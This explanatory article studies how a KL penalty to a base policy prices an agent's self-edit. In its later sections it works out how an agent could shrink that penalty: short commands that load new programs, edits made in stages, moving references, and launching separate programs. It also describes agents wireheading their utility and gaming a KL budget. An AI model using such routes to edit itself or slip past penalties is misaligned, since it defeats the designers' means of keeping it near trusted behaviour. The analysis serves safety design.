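# Pricing a self-modification as a single action under a KL penalty to a base policy

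## What are a base policy, a KL penalty and a self-edit?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn it a high total reward. Designers often also want the agent to stay close to a base policy, an established way of behaving that they know and, within limits, trust. They usually encourage this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Some agents can also edit themselves by rewriting their own code, weights or instructions. When such a self-edit is one of the available actions, the penalty applies to it as to any other action, although the edit may change thousands of later actions. No paper seems to be devoted to how much of that later behaviour the penalty accounts for. Parts of an answer appear in separate work on KL penalties, self-modifying agents, and quantilizers, which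 are a cautious alternative to agents that maximise reward.

### Policies, surprisal and divergence

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent could take in every situation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a mapping from a context and a state to a distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply or, at a finer grain, the next token (a word or a piece of one). The base policy is written β. In language-model training, it is usually the model from before reinforcement learning began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a frequent choice the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example answers.

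The surprisal of an action is the negative logarithm of its probability under the base policy, −ln β(a). An action that β takes with certainty has zero surprisal, and rarer actions have more. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats. An action with probability 1/e, about 37%, has a surprisal of one nat, or about 1.44 bits. The surprisal of a sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its actions, because their probabilities multiply.

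KL divergence compares the agent's policy π with β. It is the average, over the actions that the agent takes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / β(a)], summed over all actions a.

Suppose an agent tidies a user's files. When it finds a duplicate, it can either ask for permission or delete the file at once. The base policy asks 90% of the time and deletes 10% of the time.

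| Agent's probability of deleting at once | Divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|
| 10% (same as the base policy) | 0 nats |
| 20% | 0.04 nats |
| 50% | 0.51 nats |
| 100% | 2.30 nats |

When an agent takes an action with certainty, as in the last row, its divergence at that step is the surprisal of the action under the base policy, here −ln 0.1.

The same rise in an action's probability produces a much larger KL divergence when β almost never takes that action, and designers want this. If β deletes only once in a million times and the agent raises this to about 10%, the probability has risen by 10 percentage points, just as it does between the first two rows of the table, but the divergence is about 1.06 nats instead of 0.04. If β never deletes, any agent that sometimes does so has an infinite divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't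 do*, give this as the reason for preferring KL to measures that use only plain differences in probability, such as total variation distance. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise the reward, however trustworthy the base policy, and when the reward is faulty this is the behaviour the designers hoped to prevent.

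### The chain rule, and the penalty as a bill

An agent takes many actions in an episode, meaning one run of interaction from start to finish. Each policy, together with the environment, makes some episodes likely and others unlikely, so one can ask for the divergence between the two distributions over whole episodes. The chain rule gives the answer. In the form that Lang and colleagues prove, the divergence between two policies over an episode equals the expected sum of their divergences at the individual steps:

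KL over the episode = E [ KL at step 1 + KL at step 2 + … + KL at step H ],

where H is the number of steps and the expectation runs over the episodes that the agent itself produces.

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the derivation. The probability of an episode is the probability of the starting state multiplied, for each step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. When the agent's probability for an episode is divided by the base policy's, the environment's factors cancel, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it. Only the ratios of action probabilities remain. Taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum, and averaging over the agent's episodes gives the rule. If the file agent deletes immediately half the time and meets ten duplicates in an episode,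 with the same base probabilities each time, its divergence for the episode is ten times 0.51, or 5.1 nats.

The average is over the agent's own episodes, so each comparison is with what β would do in situations the agent has reached, including some that β would almost never reach by itself. Cohen and colleagues use a stricter variant that takes the worst case over everything the agent might observe, instead of averaging over the environment's responses. A limit on this divergence therefore holds in an unlucky run as well as in a typical one.

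The chain rule lets a KL penalty be written as a sum of penalties, one for each step. For token-level implementations, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalty on each token as a coefficient times the agent's log-probability minus the base policy's. The main reward usually arrives at the end of the answer, whereas the penalties apply token by token. The difference in log-probabilities can be negative for a single action. When the fifty-fifty file agent asks permission, the difference is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59 nats; when it deletes, the difference is +1.61. Only the average, 0.51, has to be positive. Each penalty depends on how probable the action was under the two policies at that moment, not on what the action later causes.

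### A penalty coefficient or a fixed budget

Designers can use this divergence in two ways. One is to penalise it, so that the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its divergence. The coefficient λ is then the amount of reward subtracted per nat. (Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, notes that practitioners often write the coefficient as β, which here stands for the base policy.) Lambert shows that, for a single decision, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the base probability of each action by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If deleting at once earns the file agent 1 unit more than asking does, the best policy deletes 23% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1. The base policy is the same in both cases, so lowering λ is enough to reverse its preference.

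Choosing λ takes some trial and error. Lambert recounts that in the first work to apply this kind of training to language models, the engineers set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust λ by at most 2% at each update. The controller raised λ when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Later practitioners went back to small fixed values, such as the 0.05 in one current codebase.

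A KL budget, unlike a KL penalty, is a ceiling on the expected divergence of the whole episode, and divergence below the ceiling is not penalized. Cohen and colleagues turned to budgets after failing to find a workable penalty coefficient in an experiment where a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the simulated student's replies had a positive tone. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward far outweighed the fixed penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned very little. They then built a policy that could not exceed a given total divergence, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for episodes of 256 tokens. Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000, so 10 nats is roughly the surprisal of an event that happens once in 22,000 tries.

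For a fixed task, the policy that is best under a KL penalty with coefficient λ also earns the highest reward of all policies that diverge from the base policy no more than it does, so a KL budget set at that divergence would select it too. The penalty and the budget can give different results when the agent finds a new opportunity, because a large enough reward can justify any amount of divergence under the penalty but can't raise the limit set by the budget.

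### Why anyone pays for closeness

Both devices exist because a reward function is usually an imperfect proxy for what its designers want. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly through the same score boost and never finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew long legs and fell over. An agent trained on reward alone would keep such solutions. A divergence penalty penalizes them heavily if the base policy seldom produces them.

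Cohen and colleagues require only that the trusted base policy avoid the particular bad outcomes that the designers worry about; it may be clumsy or mediocre in every other way. Outcomes that are very unlikely under the base policy then stay very unlikely for an agent whose divergence from it is small enough. However, the agent gives up the best policies along with the catastrophic ones. The usual practice also differs from the theory, because a language model's base policy is a learned imitation of people and can give real probability to things that those people would never do.

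Lambert reports that by 2026 many recipes for training tool-using agents had dropped the KL penalty to a reference model, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In a recipe he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set the penalty's coefficient to zero. He explains the trend partly by the fact that these agents learn from rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. The case for the penalty therefore now rests mostly on safety, where it is proposed as a way to keep capable agents within familiar behaviour.

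A quantilizer pursues the same aim by a different rule. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2016. In Carey's formulation, the agent ranks the base policy's actions by reward, keeps the best fraction q of them (measured by base probability), and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches plain maximisation. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. This density-ratio cap limits the divergence to at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. A 0.1-quantilizer on the file agent's base policy could delete at once every time, because the base policy already does so 10% of the time, but it could raise a one-in-a-million action only to one in 100,000. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the idea,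 gives the matching guarantee that for q = 0.1 the expected cost is at most ten times the base policy's. For tasks with many steps, Carey has the quantilizer rank and sample whole policies.

### Actions that name the next policy

A self-edit is an action that changes the policy by which the agent chooses its later actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give a simple model of it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Every action has two parts, an act on the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The act might be moving a chess piece, and the name might be a computer program that an interpreter turns into a policy. At the next step, the named policy chooses its own act and names a successor. An agent that always names the policy it is already running is "non-modifying" and behaves like an ordinary agent. The model uses names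 because no list of choices could include every policy. Each policy must respond to histories that record earlier choices, so there are always more policies than entries on the list.

An agent that learns from experience may change its behaviour without making a self-edit in this sense, because a single rule, from everything it has seen to what it does next, can describe it both before and after the change. Everitt and colleagues exclude standard learning algorithms for this reason. Their examples of self-edits include the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own source code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial, a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. Their model deliberately overstates what agents can do by letting them make any edit at any time. They use it to find out which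 agents would want to edit themselves, which depends on how an agent values its future.

Deliberate edits of this sort have begun to appear in experiments. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent read the record of its own work, wrote many candidate edits and kept one after a confirmation run on 256 tasks that the experimenters had held back from it. The overnight run that produced the edit took 7.7 hours on one GPU. Afterwards, the agent ran as an ordinary model, needed no extra compute per step and used about 8% fewer tokens per episode. The edit changed how the agent's replies began, and because each reply became part of the history that the agent read next, short replies encouraged more short replies. This matters for pricing because a single edit affects every later step of a long episode.

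The policies in the two-part model pick a single action outright, but a KL penalty requires probabilities, so we let the base policy β assign a probability to each pair of act and name. β will name itself at nearly every step, and an agent that does the same incurs almost no penalty for that half of its action. An agent that names a different policy is penalized for the surprisal of that name under β.

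### A running example

In this example, which uses invented numbers for easy arithmetic, an agent can edit itself by writing 30 tokens into the file that holds its instructions. The base policy β gives each required token a probability of e^−5, about 1 in 150, so each token has a surprisal of 5 nats. The whole edit has a surprisal of 150 nats, and β's probability of writing it is e^−150, roughly 7 in 10^66. With a penalty coefficient λ of 0.1, an agent that makes the edit with certainty incurs a penalty of 15 units of reward.

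After the edit, the agent takes 1,000 steps under the edited policy. On each step it earns 0.05 more reward, before any penalty, than the unedited agent would keep after its own penalty. For instance, if the unedited agent earned 0.60 a step and lost 0.02 to the penalty, it would keep 0.58, and the edited agent would earn 0.63 before any penalty. Over 1,000 steps, the advantage adds up to 50 units.

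Each of those steps also diverges from the base policy by 1 nat. That is a small divergence for a single step, the same as that of an agent that always takes an action β takes 37% of the time. But by the chain rule, the steps add up to 1,000 nats, nearly seven times the divergence of the edit itself. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for each step is 0.1 units of reward, twice what the step gains.

Whether the edit lowers the agent's total penalty therefore depends on which policy the later steps are compared with. They diverge from the original base policy by 1,000 nats, but they don't diverge at all from the policy that the edit installed, because the agent is doing exactly what its current policy prescribes. The edit itself adds 15 units to the penalty in either case. If the later steps are compared with the new policy, those 15 units are the whole penalty for the edit and the 1,000 steps that follow.

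## What sets the price of the edit itself?

When an agent is certain to make an edit, only one term is left in the KL formula, so the divergence equals the edit's surprisal, −ln β(edit). In the running example, the divergence is 150 nats and the penalty is 15 units of reward. Making the edit only half the time lowers the divergence to 74.3 nats, but it also halves the expected benefit, so the agent gains almost nothing by hedging.

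The best policy favors the edit only if its long-term value exceeds that of carrying on unedited by more than about 15 units. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026), a study of how language-model agents cope when the software around them changes, applies the rule for the best policy under a KL penalty to actions with later consequences by replacing immediate reward with long-term value. Each action's score is its long-term value plus λ times the logarithm of its base probability, and the policy's preference between two actions depends on the difference in their scores. For the edit, the logarithm is −150, so the score is the edit's long-term value minus 15. Carrying on unedited has a base probability close to 1, so its score is almost the same as its long-term value. The best policy therefore edits about once in 22,000 opportunities if editing is worth 14 units more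 than carrying on, and in all but about one in 22,000 if it is worth 16 units more.

### Unlikely text and harmful effects

The consequences of the edit affect that score only through the edit's long-term value, which comes from the same imperfect reward function that made a penalty necessary. The deduction of 15 units depends only on how likely β is to write those 30 tokens at that point. Their surprisal is about 216 bits, which is the length of the edit in an ideal code that gives shorter codewords to text β is more likely to write. The deduction therefore measures the information needed to specify the edit to someone who already knows β's probabilities.

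An edit can be easy to specify and still change everything the agent does afterwards. The table compares the edit from the running example with two others, again with invented numbers.

| Edit | Tokens | Average surprisal per token | Total surprisal | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command that makes the agent load a different program | 8 | 5 nats | 40 nats | 4 units |
| Edit in the running example | 30 | 5 nats | 150 nats | 15 units |
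| Harmless patch that renames settings and rewrites comments | 60 | 3 nats | 180 nats | 18 units |

The command incurs the smallest KL penalty of the three, although the program it loads could be any size and could completely replace the agent's behaviour. The agent doesn't have to write the program, only specify its location. Similarly, in Everitt and colleagues' model, an action contains the name of the next policy, and that name can be short however complicated the policy is.

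The number of tokens is also a poor guide to the price, because many tokens add almost nothing to it once the text before them is fixed. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 16.5% of the tokens logged in one training run had a recorded probability of exactly one, and therefore zero surprisal, in both the software that generated the text and the software that trained the model. A long patch made mostly of predictable code could therefore have a lower price than one very unusual word.

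The penalty also depends on context. Suppose a user asks the agent to make the edit in the running example, and the request raises the base probability of each token from e^−5 to e^−0.5, or about 61%. The edit's total surprisal falls from 150 nats to 15, and the penalty falls from 15 units to 1.5, even though the agent writes the same tokens in the same file, with the same consequences for its later behaviour.

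### One action or thirty

The price is the same whether the designers treat the edit as one action or as 30 separate tokens. This follows from the chain rule, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states for the tokens of a language model. Thirty tokens at 5 nats each add up to 150 nats, and a single action with probability e^−150 has a surprisal of 150 nats. Mu and colleagues add that the probability of the sequence must include the probability of stopping where it stops, so an edit that ends at an unlikely place has a higher price.

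The unit does matter if designers measure the average divergence per token instead of the total. When 970 tokens with no divergence follow the edit, the average over all 1,000 tokens is only 0.15 nats, and a monitor tracking it might miss the edit. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in terms of the total for a similar reason. They saw agents change their behavior for the rest of an episode with only a small total divergence.

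### Many ways to write the same edit

An agent can usually write the same edit in several ways, such as by reordering two lines, choosing a different variable name or using another command with the same effect. Mu and colleagues give the example of a JSON object and a function call that issue the same query. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that lead to it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, noticed a similar effect in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" split the probability that a model gives to a single concept.

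Suppose that 1,000 strings produce the edit in the running example and that β gives each of them a probability of e^−150. The probability of the edit is then 1,000 × e^−150, and its surprisal is

150 − ln 1,000 = 150 − 6.9 = 143.1 nats.

The penalty falls from 15 units to about 14.3. Adding equally likely variants lowers the penalty slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Halving it would take e^75 variants, or about 4 × 10^32.

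The agent gets this lower penalty only if it varies its wording. In language-model training, designers usually calculate the penalty from tokens. Mu and colleagues show that a penalty on whole outputs splits into two parts, the divergence in which action the agent takes and the average divergence in how it words that action. An agent that always writes the same one of the 1,000 strings diverges by 143.1 nats in its choice of action and 6.9 nats in its wording, for the same total of 150. If it chooses among the strings in the same proportions as the base policy, the wording adds nothing to the penalty.

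Even a fixed string has many trivial variants, because a model can build it from different tokens. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) note in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that the number of these token sequences is exponentially large. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that summing over them to get the string's exact probability is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. But ignoring the alternatives causes only a small error, which Chirkova and colleagues estimated at no more than 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases, or 0.75 nats for the running example. They found larger gaps in text with long, complex words, so the error might be greater for code full of long identifiers.

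The surprisal can fall much further when one variant is far more probable than the rest. Suppose the 8-token command in the table loads a program that behaves exactly like the policy the 30-token edit would install. β can then install that policy with either the command or the edit, with a combined probability of e^−40 + e^−150. The second term is negligible, so the surprisal of installing the policy is 40 nats, the same as for the command alone.

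Designers can't raise the price of an edit by basing it on the policy the edit installs instead of the text the agent writes. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) restates a general theorem that processing or grouping outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so grouping all strings that install the same policy either lowers the price or leaves it unchanged. The grouped price measures how often β would install the policy and, like the original price, takes no account of what that policy would do.

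### Edits made in stages

An agent might also write half the edit now and the other half later. Under a penalty coefficient, the total penalty stays the same if the tokens keep their surprisals, because each 75-nat half incurs a penalty of 7.5 units of reward. But the first half often makes the second more predictable. If each of the last 15 tokens had a surprisal of only 0.5 nats once the first 15 were in the file, the whole edit would have a total surprisal of 82.5 nats, with 91% of it in the first half. If a user or another program had already written the first half, the agent would be penalized only for the remaining 7.5 nats, or 0.75 units of reward.

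The agent can sometimes create such favourable conditions itself. For example, adding a note to the file that the instructions are out of date might have a surprisal of 20 nats and reduce the edit's surprisal from 150 nats to 60. The total would then be 80 nats. The chain rule still holds, because the note and the edit together form a different sequence of actions from the direct edit, with a higher probability under the base policy.

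In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the simulated teacher, the agent used much of its 20-nat KL budget early on to switch to saying nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, the base policy would probably have stayed silent too, so further silence added little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the episode and used the budget essentially only once. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing and only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent. Cohen and colleagues explain the small KL divergence of such switches by the simplicity of the new behaviour, and for an idealised base policy they prove a bound based on the length of the behaviour's description.

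Measurements on other language models show a similar but looser pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The two versions gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. On average, the differences were largest near the beginning of a response, where the model settles on an approach, and rose slightly again at the end. Individual responses varied widely, with large differences scattered throughout. None of these models was editing itself, so the results make it plausible that the KL penalty for a self-edit would also be concentrated near the start, but they don't show how strong the effect would be.

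Making the edit in stages matters more when the KL budget resets every episode. A budget of 100 nats rules out making the 150-nat edit with certainty in one episode. But if the file keeps its contents between episodes, the agent can write 75 nats' worth in each of two episodes and stay within the budget both times. The theory of Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem by treating the agent's lifetime as one episode with a single limit.

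### Edits with an infinite price

An edit that the base policy would never make has an infinite penalty, just as deleting did for the file agent when β never deleted. A single impossible token is enough, because the chain rule still holds when one term is infinite, and the other 29 tokens can't bring the total back down. Only an infinite penalty works as a prohibition, because no reward can outweigh it.

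Language models don't normally produce such zeros. Their last step is a softmax, a function that takes the exponential of each token's score and rescales the results to sum to one. Exponentials are always positive, so every token keeps some probability and every edit the agent could write has a finite price.

Zeros appear when designers truncate the distribution by removing unlikely tokens before the model samples. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and ε-sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability threshold. The model then divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, as *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes. Each token in the running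 example has a base probability of about 0.67%, so ε-sampling with a threshold of 1% would remove all 30 and raise the price of the edit from 150 nats to infinity.

This happens only if the designers truncate the base policy when they calculate the penalty. In practice, designers usually truncate the agent's own sampling. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and recipes and found, for example, that the ROLL framework samples with a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled, 7 made no correction for the difference between the probabilities used for sampling and those used for learning. Truncating only the agent may keep it from trying the edit, but the price stays at 150 nats, and the agent can make the edit if training later makes the necessary tokens likely enough to enter the permitted set.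 *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes how to apply the same truncation inside the training software by setting the scores of removed tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, although its experiments ran without truncation.

Software can also reduce an infinite penalty to a modest one by setting a minimum probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* examined a method that, to avoid numerical errors, treats any probability below 10^−8 as 10^−8 when it compares two distributions. A KL penalty with the same minimum would limit the surprisal of any single token to 18.4 nats. If one token of the edit had a base probability of zero and the other 29 kept their 5 nats, the edit's total surprisal would be 163.4 nats. The penalty would be about 16.3 units of reward, only slightly more than before.

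Truncation removes tokens because they are unlikely, so it blocks rare harmless edits along with rare dangerous ones, and it leaves a dangerous edit available if the edit's tokens are likely under β. It also has to block every route to the same modified policy. An infinite KL penalty on the 30-token edit makes no difference if the 8-token command installs the same policy with a penalty of 40 nats. Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that gives zero probability to actions a trusted person might never take, which would at least base the prohibition on trust instead of rarity.

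## Which policy are the later actions compared with?

In the running example, the agent takes 1,000 more steps after the edit, and the designers' software also compares each of these steps with a reference policy. A frozen reference is always the original base policy β, while a moving reference is the edited policy that the agent is now running.

No published source appears to work out what the two rules cost an agent that edits itself, but both totals follow from the chain rule. Write π′ for the edited policy, and suppose that the agent makes the edit with certainty and then takes T more steps. Its divergence is the surprisal of the edit plus one expected divergence for each later step:

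Frozen reference: −ln β(edit) + E [ KL(π′‖β) at step 1 + … + KL(π′‖β) at step T ]

Moving reference: −ln β(edit) + E [ KL(π′‖π′) at step 1 + … + KL(π′‖π′) at step T ] = −ln β(edit)

The later terms in the second line are zero whatever π′ does, because each one averages ln [π′(a)/π′(a)] = ln 1 = 0. A policy that deleted every file it found would add no more to the total than one that tidied them.

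| Running example | Frozen reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the edit | 150 nats | 150 nats |
| Divergence of the 1,000 later steps | 1,000 nats | 0 nats |
| Total penalty at λ = 0.1 | 115 units | 15 units |
| Advantage in reward | 50 units | 50 units |
| Net result of editing | −65 units | +35 units |

An agent that maximises reward minus penalty therefore makes the edit if the reference moves and rejects it if the reference is frozen, even though the edit and the behaviour that follows are the same in both cases.

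With a moving reference, an agent can even gain from an edit that leaves its behaviour exactly as it was. Suppose again that the unedited agent earns 0.60 units a step and loses 0.02 of them to the penalty. If a 150-nat edit installs a copy of the agent's present policy, the agent still earns 0.60 units a step but no longer loses the 0.02. Over 1,000 steps it avoids 20 units of penalty, while the edit itself incurs a penalty of 15.

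### Why a frozen reference gives no advantage

Under a frozen reference, an agent can't lower its penalty for a given way of behaving by editing itself first. Suppose one agent makes the edit and then follows π′, while another leaves its instructions alone but uses the same action probabilities as π′ at every later step. The environment responds to an action the same way whichever agent takes it, so later events have the same probabilities for both agents, and their expected rewards are equal. Their later penalties also match term by term, because each depends only on the agent's action probabilities and on β's.

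The two agents differ only at the moment of the edit. The first makes the edit, which has a surprisal of 150 nats, while the second carries on without it, as β almost always does, with a surprisal close to zero. The second agent therefore finishes ahead by λ times the edit's surprisal, which is 15 units here.

In the running example, copying the edited policy's behaviour without making the edit would bring 50 units of extra reward and 100 units of penalty, a net loss of 50 units, compared with a net loss of 65 for making the edit. If the edited policy diverged from β by only 0.2 nats a step, copying it would bring a net gain of 30 units and making the edit a net gain of 15. An agent that could copy the behaviour would have no reason to edit. If the agent had already found the best policy available to it under the penalty, switching to any other available behaviour would bring no net gain,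 so every edit that gave it no new ability would lose at least the penalty on the edit itself.

This proof assumes that the edit changes only which policy runs. In particular, β must give the later actions the same probabilities whether or not the edit is in the file, which may be false if β reads that file. The proof also assumes that the unedited agent can behave as π′ does.

An edit can be worth its penalty when it gives the agent an ability it lacked. For example, the edited policy might search faster and finish tasks that the old one had to abandon. Suppose this edit brings the same 50 units of extra reward, but the later steps diverge from β by only 0.1 nats each. The later penalty is then 10 units and the penalty for the edit itself is 15, which leaves a net gain of 25. Everitt and colleagues note that designers might want to allow edits that save computing time and leave behaviour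 essentially unchanged. A frozen reference allows such edits if the benefit of the saved time outweighs the penalty for their surprisal.

Under a moving reference, the edit can benefit the agent without making it more capable. An unedited agent that behaved like π′ would incur 100 units of penalty. The edit replaces those with 15, so the agent incurs 85 fewer units for exactly the same behavior.

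### How the reference comes to move

A frozen reference model needs no further training, but it must process every sequence the agent generates, which can take a lot of compute at scale, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

To calculate the penalty, software needs the probabilities of the agent's tokens under the reference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Suppose the software uses whichever policy is stored as the current one as the reference. At launch that is β, and the agent departs from β's suggestions only when the extra reward justifies the penalty, as the designers intended. Then the agent overwrites the stored policy with π′ and starts to follow π′ directly. The software now compares π′ with itself, so every penalty is zero, even though nobody has changed the penalty code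 or decided to change the reference.

Systems that improve themselves often use their latest version as the standard of comparison. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their validation rule accepts a new version if its estimated gains on tasks the current agent fails are large enough to cover possible losses on tasks it already handles. The accepted version then becomes the reference agent for the next round. This suits their aim of raising expected reward with each accepted version, and their rule measures changes in reward instead of KL divergence. But designers who added a KL penalty to such a system might well use its existing reference agent as the base policy, which would then change with every accepted edit.

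Engineers training language models sometimes deliberately change the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training runs in which the KL term increasingly dominated the objective and the policy's updates became smaller. To fix this, the engineers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy.

Suppose training reaches the best policy for a single decision, which multiplies β's probabilities by exp(reward/λ), and the designers then reset the reference to that policy. The next best policy multiplies by the same factor again, so the combined factor is exp(2 × reward/λ). This is the same result as keeping β as the reference and halving λ. The file agent described at the beginning, which deletes duplicates at once 23% of the time when λ = 1, would do so 45% of the time after one reset.

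Trainers have good reasons to reset the reference. With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak if the policy is to come close to the highest possible reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that with resets several families of algorithms can come close to it even under a strong penalty, because each stage of training has to make only a local improvement. In experiments, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets also led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy matter less and the learned reward was more accurate. A designer who uses the penalty for safety may still prefer a frozen reference, because it keeps the policy at a distance from the maximum reward, and that distance offers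 protection if the reward function is faulty.

Training resets also differ from self-edits in who controls them. Engineers choose when to reset the reference during training and which snapshot to use, whereas an agent that edits itself under a moving reference makes both choices itself.

### When later actions count as events in the environment

The reference can move even if the software keeps an untouched copy of β. This can happen if the edit launches the new policy as a separate program and the software applies the penalty only to the original agent's actions. Everything the new program does then enters the record as something the original agent observed.

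The environment's probabilities cancel in the chain rule, and the new program's actions now count as part of the environment. If β had launched the same program, the program would have taken the same actions with the same probabilities. The 1,000 later steps therefore add nothing to the penalty, which is only the 150 nats for the launch.

This total is the correct divergence between the agent's episodes and those that would follow if β chose the actions at the start and any program it launched were allowed to run. The frozen total of 1,150 nats is also correct, but as the divergence from episodes in which β chooses every action itself.

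Everitt and colleagues define both kinds of future, although for a different purpose. In their model, each action names the policy that will choose the next one. Their "realistic measure" is the probability distribution over histories when these edits take effect, so that each action comes from the policy the previous action named. Their "ignorant measure" is the distribution when the edits have no effect and the initial policy chooses every action.

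The realistic and ignorant measures were defined for deterministic policies, but the definitions extend naturally to a base policy with probabilities. Under the realistic measure, if β makes the edit, its later actions come from π′. The agent's later actions also come from π′, so they add no divergence, and the total is 150 nats, as with the moving reference. The ignorant measure compares the agent's later actions with those of the original β, which gives 1,150 nats, as with the frozen reference.

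The ignorant measure is wrong as a forecast of what would happen after β edited itself. It is still the more useful comparison for a designer who trusts β's ordinary behaviour, because such a designer doesn't also trust every program that β might install once in e^150 attempts.

### Which future the agent expects

The choice of reference fixes the penalty that the software will record. Whether the agent makes the edit depends on the penalty it expects, and so on how it forecasts and evaluates its own future. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. They give each history a utility between 0 and 1 and multiply later utilities by a discount factor γ, slightly less than 1, for each step of delay. An agent values an action as

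E [ utility after this step + γ × value of continuing under policy p ].

A realistic agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and takes p to be the policy that the action names. An ignorant agent also uses its current utility function but takes p to be its current policy, as if an edit had no effect on its later choices. A hedonistic agent evaluates each step with the utility function it will have at that step.

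A hedonistic agent has an incentive to modify itself. If it installs a utility function that always returns 1, every later step gets the maximum score, and its total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest value any agent can have. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and, instead of a move, submits a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. After that it has no reason to play well, and its only remaining concern is that someone might restore the old function.

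An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world but make different edits to the agent, because it expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions either way. It may therefore accidentally install a harmful policy or damage its own circuits.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy the agent later installs also acts optimally, judged by the original utility function. If the agent were about to install a policy that would do worse in some situation that might follow, taking the same action in the world while keeping the old policy would have a higher value, so an optimal agent would do that instead. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, and an installed policy may act badly in others. The agent may also make harmless edits, such as replacing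 its code with an equivalent program.

Hibbard (2012) gives an earlier and weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent chooses an action and its next policy together, and it changes policy only for a strictly higher value. Assuming a constant discount factor and an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, he proves that the agent never changes policy. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to be better in at least one situation at the next step. But the original agent would choose the best available pair of action and policy there too, so the other policy could not do better.

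Everitt and colleagues observe that this shows only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is true even for ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that choose at random between equally good edits. This is more useful for a safety argument, because designers want to know that a harmful edit can't happen.

### Why the theorems do not carry over automatically

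Both proofs assume that utility depends on what the agent does in the world and what it observes. A KL penalty also depends on how probable the action was. The file agent's penalty for deleting a duplicate is 1.61 nats if it deletes half the time and 2.30 nats if it always deletes, although the file disappears in both cases. The theorems also require utilities between 0 and 1, but surprisal has no upper limit.

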